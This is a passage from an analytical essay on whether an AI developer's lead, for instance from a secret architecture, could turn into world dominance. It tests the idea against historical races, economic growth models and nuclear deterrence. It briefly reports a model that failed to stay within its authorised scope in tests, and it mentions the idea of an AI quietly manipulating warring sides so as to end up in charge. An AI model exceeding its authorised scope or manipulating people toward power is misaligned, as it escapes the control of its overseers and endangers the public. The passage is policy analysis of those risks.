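A follower working at 30 times human speed finishes copying the leader's last discovery just as the leader finishes its next one of the same size, so the follower falls no further behind. At 10 times human speed, it still falls further behind every month, even though it is far faster than any human laboratory.

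In the scenario *AI 2027*, the American leader does research at 25 times the ordinary rate in August 2027, and its Chinese rival at 10 times. The rival would keep pace if copying an advance took less than 40% of the original work, which is easy to believe. Kokotajlo estimates that later in the scenario, AI six months out of date would be about 100 times slower at research than the leader's current AI, so copying would have to take less than 1% of the original work. Stealing the whole model might meet that condition, but getting a few clues from a product on sale would not. He adds that even if a follower only three months behind could copy a product in a month or two, the product would probably be obsolete by then.

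A follower may be able to use another company's AI to catch up. If several leading companies sell access to their models, a German manufacturer could use an American model to copy another American company's robot, and the seller would have little reason to object. Davidson points out that a single dominant developer that had designed the robot itself would have a strong reason to refuse access. Followers would therefore catch up more easily behind two or three competing leaders than behind a lone leader with a secret architecture.

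A company might also use its architecture only to speed up its own research. Rivals would then have no product to examine and would have to rediscover the idea through ordinary algorithmic progress, where a tenfold gain takes most of a year (Section 4).

### What hides a lead and what uses it up

The lags in the table are between models that outsiders could test. The lead inside the companies is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own.

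Release dates can understate how far behind a rival is. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. A rival that matched it four months after the release would have been eight months behind the announcement, and further behind the day the first version worked. The released o3 may have been better than the announced version, in which case the understatement would be smaller. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. Its data include a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that is marked as unreleased and has no score.

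A developer can also give a model to selected partners first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders may then know roughly how good the model is, but most rivals can't query it and so can't distil it. This lets the leader earn some money while lengthening its lead.

Pausing training slows a developer down more than shelving a release does. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving the release makes OpenAI look less advanced than it is, but its researchers still know everything they learned from building the model. OpenAI also said in August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. If its rivals carried on and OpenAI's other research didn't make up the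 difference, its lead shrank by up to two weeks.

A two-week pause matters little to a six-month lead while progress is slow. If capability doubled every month, though, a leader three months ahead would have systems 8 times as capable as the follower's, and a two-week pause would reduce that to about 5.7 times. A follower that learns mainly from the leader's releases would also slow somewhat during the pause, so the lead would shrink by less than two weeks.

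In a passage that Qian quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Measurements of the lead don't show how much is enough either. The American lead was about eight months in April 2026, based on CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4, and about five weeks in July, based on Kimi K3's general ranking. Neither figure includes anything the American companies had not yet released.

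## What past technological leads achieved

Leads of a few months or years are common in the history of strategic weapons. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dated six races between the United States and the Soviet Union and estimated the winner's lead in each.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
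| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads (MIRV) | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Neither country came close to dominating the world through any of these leads. Three of them lasted four months or less, no longer than the lags between AI developers today. But the leads of three to five years didn't end the rivalry either.

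The lags depend on which milestone is used. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen device in August 1953, nine months after the first American one. Bostrom's figure of 36 months matches the first Soviet test of a full two-stage bomb, in November 1955. For intercontinental missiles, the choice of milestone even changes which country led. The Soviet Union flew one successfully in August 1957, 15 months before the United States flew one over its full range, so the United States led only if one counts from entry into service.

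Bostrom also chose races in which both sides were willing to spend enormous sums. Britain took until 1952 to test an atomic bomb, France until 1960 and China until 1964. Without the Soviet programme, the American monopoly would have lasted about seven years instead of four. So a lag depends on how determined and rich the best-placed rival is, as well as how hard the technology is to build.

Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, offers a parallel to a secret AI architecture. Cryptographers at Britain's signals intelligence agency knew two of its main ideas from the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics discovered the ideas independently in 1976 and 1978. As far as is publicly known, Britain gained no great strategic advantage from its lead of several years. The ideas became valuable mainly when millions of computers used them, which could hardly happen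 while they were secret.

The longest lead in the table, in MIRVs, did affect the nuclear balance. As the American Academy of Arts & Sciences explains, putting several warheads on a missile in a silo makes that missile a tempting target, because an enemy can hope to destroy them all with one or two of its own. Missiles on submarines are not such tempting targets, because an attacker can't find the submarines. A lead in one weapon can therefore threaten part of a rival's forces and leave the rest almost untouched.

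### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* dates the first Soviet test to August 1949. If any lead in the table could have been decisive, it was this one. The United States did not dominate the world in those 49 months, either because it could not or because it chose not to. The reason matters for AI because, if the United States held back by choice, a less scrupulous leader might not.

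People still disagree about whether the United States' early lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive advantage. In *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought that it probably was, and that the United States could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Others replied that the United States had too few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them.

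#### Bombs and bombers

The size of the US nuclear arsenal supports the sceptics, at least for the first few years. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures than the US government's declassified count, but both show very few bombs before 1948.

| Year | Gartner | US government |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |
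| 1950 | 369 | 299 |

The early arsenal was weaker than even these totals suggest. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, the first mass-produced bomb went into production only in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought these numbers excessive. The United States reached the minimum only in 1949, the year its monopoly ended, and more than half of the bombs it had by then were less than a year old.

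The bombs also needed aircraft. Military Wiki lists 46 B-29 bombers that could carry atomic weapons, and a later batch of 19. The B-29s were slow compared with the new jet fighters, and they needed bases much closer to the Soviet Union than the United States was. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan, Pincher, that relied on Britain as the main base. Pincher had no detailed list of targets, because American intelligence knew too little about the Soviet Union.

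By 1949 an atomic attack could have killed millions of people, but American planners didn't expect it to win a war by itself. They examined an offensive against 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would neither make the country surrender nor critically weaken its leaders' hold on the population. They thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. One reader of Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. He thought losing a few more cities would only have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe.

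Stopping the Soviet bomb programme would have been a smaller task than conquering the country. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that much of the programme was spread over secret sites, which bombers could not attack without knowing their locations. He also wrote that some American planners expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb. Planners who expected that had little reason to risk an attack in the second year of the American monopoly. He concluded that the United States would have gained a decisive advantage after ten years of monopoly, but not after four.

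#### Preventive war and international control

Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann, who became a consultant to RAND in 1948, thought that war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union was inevitable and recommended attacking first. President Truman's government never adopted the idea. In April 1950 the policy paper NSC-68 rejected a surprise attack. It said that the attack was unlikely to make the Soviet Union seek terms or keep its army out of Western Europe, and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

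The United States also gained little from merely having the bomb. In February 1948 communists took full control of Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing. According to CrimeReads, the army's chief of staff, Omar Bradley, saw no sign the following month that the Soviet Union would moderate its behaviour. That June it blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have deterred something worse, such as an invasion of Western Europe, but nobody can tell whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

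The American nuclear monopoly might instead have led to a shared world authority. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear work, with no veto for states that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and communist states, a minority in the United Nations, expected to be outvoted. The United States could not impose its terms despite its lead.

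In 1945 and 1946 the United States could not have dominated the world even if it had wanted to. By 1949 it could have done terrible damage, but its planners doubted that this would bring victory, and its government didn't want to try. Its lack of capacity was partly a result of its lack of intent, since it sent most of its soldiers home after the war and didn't rush to build bombs. A government set on domination would have had more soldiers and bombs by 1949, but it would also have alarmed the allies whose bases it needed.

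Secrecy made it harder to reconsider those choices. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law on atomic energy, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. A company that hid an important architecture might likewise leave its own government unable to judge how strong the country was.

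One participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks the nuclear case is a poor guide to AI because software is so easy to copy. The United States needed years to go from one bomb to hundreds, whereas an AI developer can run a new model on every chip it owns as soon as training ends. Easy copying removes one delay, but a developer that wanted weapons would still have to build them, find its rival's forces and persuade people to give the orders. In the 1940s, those steps took up most of the lead.

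### HMS Dreadnought

Like a new AI architecture, the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, got its advantage from how its builders combined parts that mostly existed already. Earlier battleships typically carried four heavy guns and many lighter ones. *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship afloat.

Kokotajlo lists *Dreadnought* among the ships that made earlier fleets obsolete, meaning that a single new ship could have defeated all the old ones together. This is a large exaggeration in her case. She could fire eight of her ten heavy guns to one side, and a typical older battleship could fire four, so two older ships together could fire as many. Her speed and more accurate long-range fire gave her a further advantage, but she could not have defeated a whole navy.

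Rivals soon built ships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. Germany's first, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, 34 months after *Dreadnought*, and the first American one followed in January 1910. An Italian designer had published a similar proposal in 1903, and the United States and Japan were both planning ships with many heavy guns before *Dreadnought* was finished. Britain's advantage lay largely in building the ship in little more than a year.

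The design also devalued Britain's own fleet, the largest in the world. Suppose a leader has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20, and each builds ten new ships worth three old ones apiece. The leader now has the equivalent of 70 old ships and the rival has 50, so the leader's advantage has fallen from 2:1 to 1.4:1. Britain stayed ahead of Germany by building more of the new ships, which took money and shipyards. Admiral John Fisher, who was behind *Dreadnought*, had suggested destroying the German fleet in harbour without warning, but by his own account the King told him he must be mad.

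An AI company would lose less of its existing strength in this way, because most of its chips would also run the new architecture. Some of its experience with the old design would become less useful, and perhaps some of its software and specialised chips would too. A rival with many chips could start building as soon as it learned the new design, like a navy that already had empty shipyards and needed only the plans.

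The ironclad warship is an even clearer case of a follower overtaking the leader. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in November 1859. Britain, which had a stronger iron industry, launched the larger, iron-hulled *Warrior* thirteen months later and soon had more ironclads than France.

### Leads that brought conquest

Britain's industrial lead lasted much longer than its lead in battleships. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769, and Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, left anyway and had similar machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, so the lead in that case was 21 years. Britain's lead in other industries lasted into the middle of the nineteenth century.

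Britain used its wealth to build the world's strongest navy and largest empire, but it still needed Russian, Prussian and Austrian armies to defeat Napoleon. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23% in 1880. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist invasion depended mainly on its allies and the size of its forces and economy. On that account, industry let Britain, a medium-sized country, compete with larger neighbours but not rule them.

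#### Cortés and Pizarro

The technological gap was far wider in Mexico and Peru. Iron had spread through the Near East before 1000 BC, but neither the Aztecs nor the Incas smelted it, so by that measure the Spanish were more than 2,500 years ahead. The Spanish also had steel swords, guns, horses and ocean-going ships.

One reader of Grace's summary called the Spanish conquests an example of a decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men had twice defeated millions of people. Others replied that the Spanish had taken rulers hostage, brought diseases and gained many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have human allies too. It might advise one side in a world war, or quietly manipulate several sides, and be in charge when the war ended.

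Historians have moved away from crediting the Spanish conquests to a few brilliant Spaniards. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses local allies and disease, and shows how incomplete Spanish control remained for decades. When Cortés first occupied the Aztec capital, without a large local army, its people drove him out and he suffered heavy losses. He took it in 1521 with tens of thousands of local soldiers, after smallpox had killed much of the population. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just after a civil war, and an independent Inca state held out until 1572. But Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that historians shouldn't neglect technology, because the Aztecs saw how much Spanish weapons and ships mattered.

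A later essay by Kokotajlo on the conquests adds a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 without an epidemic weakening his opponents. He too had local help, and he gained control of ports and sea routes but not the large inland states.

Kokotajlo's reply about allies is right, but it means a leader needs more than better technology. Cortés won partly because the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours already hated them, and his allies didn't foresee what Spanish rule would bring. A company with a better AI would need rivals who were similarly divided and failed to see the danger, and being ahead wouldn't guarantee either.

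#### The Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is the best modern example of a technological gap that brought a quick and one-sided victory. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the coalition in troops and tanks in the field. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner lists coalition losses of 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses of 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the outcome to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and sensors that let tank crews see through darkness and dust.

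The ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, and the coalition could use Saudi bases and had months to prepare. Military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone can't explain the result. Some American marines fought in tanks of a much older design and still lost very few. He thinks the new weapons were so deadly because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly or post enough sentries, which skilled coalition troops could exploit. A better-trained army with Iraq's equipment might have lost far fewer tanks.

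The coalition also had limited aims, and it left Saddam Hussein in power after freeing Kuwait. In 2003 an American-led force with even better technology removed him within weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents. Both wars show that an army with a technological lead of decades can destroy a medium-sized country's army very quickly, but neither involved a rival of similar wealth, let alone the rest of the world.

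### Broad adoption or hard imitation

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that power shifts towards countries that spread a general-purpose technology widely, more than towards those that invent it or dominate the newest industry. In the first of the three industrial revolutions he studies, Britain had many mechanics who could put machinery to use across the economy. In the second, the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and trained engineers through many industries, even though Germany led in much of chemistry. In the third, Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, which spread computers more widely.

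Ding's history supports Narayanan's view that wide use matters more than reaching a milestone first. But Ding's cases are about national economic power, and none includes a technology that could do engineers' work. AI might train or replace the kind of workers whose scarcity slowed earlier revolutions.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli find in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that leads in weapons technology have become easier to keep. They compare Germany's imitation of Britain's *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany could draw on industries much like Britain's and caught up within a few years. China stole plans and spent heavily but still struggled, especially with engines. The Gillis attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts that must work together, and much of the knowledge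 needed to build it comes from the experience of particular teams, which spies can't easily steal.

Ding and the Gillis are partly answering different questions. A country can become richer through technology that everyone has, while its rival keeps a lead in fighter aircraft. They disagree more directly about what a leader should protect. On Ding's account, a government that restricts a technology to keep it from rivals may lose more by slowing its own adoption than it gains. On the Gillis' account, a rival can stay behind for decades because it lacks the know-how to build a few very complex systems.

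A secret architecture seems closer to *Dreadnought* than to the F-22 in how easily rivals could copy it. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that someone could explain the essential recipe for an advanced model, including its architecture, in a one-hour call. He grants that large training runs need practical experience, but thinks Chinese developers already have it. The advantage might become harder to copy if a leader's AI designed weapons that no human team fully understood. Bostrom similarly suggests that a close follower benefits from the leader's progress, as a cyclist gets shelter from the rider ahead, but that one who falls too far back may be unable to use the leader's newest ideas because they rest on a different technical foundation.

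### Does the required lead shrink as progress quickens?

Kokotajlo's argument from proportion works only if fewer months of lead are enough for dominance when progress is faster. To test this against history, we would need to know the shortest lead that was enough at several different speeds of progress. We can rarely learn that from the cases above, because a leader who won might have won with a much shorter lead, and one who didn't dominate might not have tried.

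The Gulf War shows only that a lead of 20 to 30 years was enough against Iraq, if Aschenbrenner's estimate is right. The gap in Mexico was far larger than any follower in AI would face. Britain didn't attack Germany in 1907, and the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in 1948, so neither case shows how long a lead a determined country would have needed.

Imagined battles between weapons from different years support the claim better. Kokotajlo thinks that Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that an extra four years' progress in fighters, tanks, manufacturing or codebreaking would have reversed the outcome of the Second World War. Designers were improving aircraft unusually fast during that war, so a few years plausibly mattered more than they had in the 1920s. But these are judgements about battles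 that never happened, and winning a battle at sea or in the air is much easier than ruling a continent.

In some real wars, a technological lead did not bring victory, and people tend to leave these cases out. Germany first used a long-range ballistic missile in combat in September 1944, years before any rival had one, and surrendered eight months later. The missile was inaccurate and expensive, and Germany was running out of fuel and soldiers. A search limited to technological leads that preceded victories would miss this case.

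If progress ran 12 times as fast as in the 1940s, the 49-month US nuclear monopoly would shrink to about four months. A leader could do as much in those four months as the United States could have done in four years only if bomb production, aircraft construction, intelligence work and political decisions also ran 12 times as fast. If only research accelerated, the leader would have excellent designs but very few weapons when the follower caught up. Fearon similarly argues that a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm still needs factories, and that an army has to make thousands of further decisions before it can fight with the swarm.

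Bostrom notes that leads have also become shorter. China kept the secret of silk for well over two thousand years, and Europeans took about a thousand years to learn to make porcelain. By the twentieth century, rivals usually needed months or years to catch up. This is evidence that faster communication helps followers, but it is little evidence of how long a would-be conqueror's lead must last.

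The historical record gives the claim some support for particular kinds of weapons, where a few years of rapid progress could make a large difference in battle. It gives hardly any support for world domination, which nobody has ever achieved. Most of the dozen or so cases here are famous because something dramatic happened, and they differ in wealth, geography, disease and political aims as well as in technology. With so few cases and so many differences, both people who already found the claim plausible and people who doubted it could keep their views.

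## Whether a large capability gap would give power over rivals

Suppose automated research has widened the lead until the owner of the secret architecture has far better AI than any of its rivals. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the claim that dominance would follow needs its own argument, because it may not be possible to build any AI that would give a modern superpower a decisive strategic advantage. People who want their country to race for AI often assume this claim. A leader could try to get such an advantage by producing more than everyone else or by making its rivals' weapons useless.

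### Outgrowing everyone else

The economic route requires no attack and needn't break any international rule. Davidson's essay for Forethought starts from the fact that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would still be eight times its size a century later.

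Human-level AI and robots could change this because a country could turn its output directly into more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, and the growth rate itself would rise. This is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, applied to whole countries. Because growth speeds up as an economy expands, a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one and eventually produce almost everything. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up significantly, and the argument fails without that acceleration.

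Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow its rivals. Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so the largest bloc grows fastest, and the largest country may be outside it. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If every country got the new AI at once and the United States refused to trade, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest.

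Davidson thinks that leading in AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The factor of eight presumably applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times the current American share of 25% would be 200%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

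Even a country with 70% of world output would suffer if it stopped trading, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts everybody's output to a third. The leader keeps its share of world output and can still outgrow the others once growth resumes. Recovering takes about 1.6 doublings of output, which is 11 days if output doubles every week and 19 months if it doubles every year. At the slower pace, a follower six months behind in AI would catch up long before the leader's economy recovered. The leader might do better to withdraw from trade gradually, or to use the threat of withdrawal to get a trade deal that preserved its advantage.

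The hardest condition to meet is the one from the dispute over copying. The leading country would have to make a large, coordinated effort to keep new technology from spreading, even though its own companies would profit from selling it abroad. Davidson doubts that the United States, as it is now, would make that effort, or that its people would want to shut out friendly democracies and become poorer themselves.

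Members of a winning bloc might also worry that some of their partners would later split off and leave them behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't have this problem because its government could prevent a breakaway.

Like Kokotajlo, Davidson thinks the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

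### A company with nine months

Davidson also asked whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating research before anyone else, then using its better algorithms to attract investment and buy most of the world's chips. Its AI would then do nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking. But production also takes physical capital, such as machines and factories, and the company would need more than half of that too.

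He puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. He generously lets the company start with $1 trillion and have nine more months before a rival has comparable AI and chips. The company then has to double its capital about once a month:

$1 trillion × 2<sup>9</sup> = $512 trillion

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as the table shows for a company that starts with $1 trillion.

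| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson estimated that the doubling time would be about a year just after human-level AI arrives. At that pace, the company would own less than half a percent of the world's capital at the end of its nine months. Even if it started with $10 trillion, it would still have to double its capital about every seven weeks.

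Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also estimates that an economy could reproduce itself in roughly a year if labour were free. He based this on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. According to Forethought, his result holds even with heavy regulation. Someone who reposted the interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that such analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

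Davidson soon added a note to his essay saying he now found the faster case more plausible. His estimate of a year assumed AI that had just reached human level. After a software intelligence explosion, a company would start building with much better AI, which might design far better robots and factories. He didn't give a new doubling time, and the essay still concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't.

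The correction is reasonable, but it also changes when the nine months begin. If the company uses its whole lead to improve software, it can't build anything before its rival finishes the same explosion. It has the full nine months only if the rival finishes nine months later. With a six-month lead, like the one held by the company with the secret architecture, it would have to double its capital about every three weeks, and it couldn't hide hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of new factories.

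### Why wealth has not overcome nuclear weapons

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that even an enormous economy would let a country dictate to its rivals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little influence there on matters Russia's leaders care about enough. The United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea and have had little success coercing it.

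They attribute this to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares conflicts without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States, but its leader plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

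Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that allows complete world domination, so a leader in AI would have to overcome Russia, China and the other nuclear powers. With a smaller advantage, it could still overpower states without nuclear weapons or take export markets from states that have them. It might even win a war against a nuclear state over territory that the state didn't consider vital.

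Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to prevent a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons: destroy all of the weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike"; disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate; or stop the surviving missiles in flight.

#### Submarines, mobile missiles and command networks

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. An AI system might find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or deploy decoys. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic for the attacker.

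The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States was never able to carry out a splendid first strike.

Russia and China also keep some missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Finding these suits AI better, because intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. But cheap countermeasures work here too. A state can put netting over roads, build dummy launchers and move the real ones faster or at night, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

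Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks on command networks are the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. They need little new hardware, so the leader in AI could prepare them faster than a fleet of underwater drones. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that AI is being built more closely into nuclear command systems, which could give an attacker new weaknesses to exploit. Still, states keep parts of these systems off outside networks, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Retaliation may not need a working network either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, and the attacker would have to find and destroy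 the weapons during the delay.

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy all of its weapons at the same moment, on the first attempt. Suppose the rival has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance for each, that rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance that at least one survives to retaliate. In practice the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that worked once would probably work again.

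The attacker wouldn't know these probabilities anyway, because nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would launch hundreds of missiles on that basis.

Some strategists would accept destroying only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little. China, for example, has about 600 warheads, so about 60 would survive. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who accepted that reasoning might act on a smaller technological lead, or make threats that a rival had to take seriously.

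### Whether a large enough lead would end deterrence

Davidson thinks a large enough technological lead would bring military dominance. Having twice a rival's output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, which would be enough for dominance, according to the summary of his conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* The 30 years presumably come from how long output has historically taken to double. But the same conversion would put the United States almost 120 years ahead of Russia.

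The comparison isn't quite fair to Davidson. The United States has more than twice as many people as Russia, and Russia can use many of the technologies that Americans invented. He has in mind a gap created by new inventions that the rival can't yet copy. Even so, output is a poor measure of such a lead. The leader would need inventions that defeat nuclear weapons in particular, and it could have a vastly larger economy without having any such inventions.

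In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects such inventions, including impenetrable missile defences. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case. Pimpale argues that finding and intercepting nuclear weapons is physically possible, and that the main obstacle has been cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country. That country could then afford huge networks of surveillance satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

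Pimpale's figures don't yet justify his forecast of a tenfold saving on interceptors. That saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. It would have to get a hundred times cheaper to reach $100,000, the price at which he thinks interceptors become a bargain. He supports his forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from parts and manufacturing. Pimpale points out that some parts are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them, so further savings are possible, but he doesn't show that the total would reach a factor of ten.

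Another disadvantage of interceptors in orbit is that most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean missile. At that rate, 40,000 interceptors would stop about 25 such missiles launched together from one place. The interceptors might only have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike, and much better ones would reduce the number needed per missile. But a rival that expected this could rely more on nuclear weapons that don't travel by missile.

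Fearon objects more generally that if people are free to assume AI will have any capability physics allows, no defence will seem adequate. In his view, AI could end nuclear deterrence only if it enabled something like mind control and one side got it first. That goes too far, since a combination of many lesser advances might also end deterrence. But he is right that the attacker would need great confidence in all of them.

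#### Years or months

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would give their owners time even against a rival with superintelligence. It argues that China, which has its own AI industry, could probably use that time to improve its nuclear forces fast enough to keep an American first strike too risky. Russia has a much larger arsenal but hardly any ability to compete in AI, so it would eventually fall behind. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on trade, so the country leading in AI could disarm or pressure them more easily.

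A six-month lead is especially hard to use for anything the leader must build. The American government estimates that its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, will take three years, which the essay calls generous. To finish in six months, the leader would have to build it six times as fast while its rivals watched. Rivals can't build new submarines that quickly either, but they can put out decoys, disperse their launchers and raise their alert level within days or weeks. A higher alert level makes accidents more likely, so the leader's progress could be very dangerous without giving it any control over its rivals.

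Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals adapt. He sees one important exception to the defender's advantage. If AI suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence that a state already collects, that state's rivals might not notice. This could open a window for a first strike without new satellites or factories. The state would still have to test the system, change its war plans and persuade its leaders, and he expects institutions to make these changes more slowly than AI improves.

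The leader could also avoid a direct test of deterrence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state might demand a series of small concessions, none of them worth a nuclear war, while using propaganda and deniable cyberattacks to weaken its rival. This could work over years, but a leader with only a few months would have to push hard, and nobody can reliably predict which demand a frightened government will decide is worth a nuclear war.

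### What others could do before the lead becomes decisive

#### Sabotage

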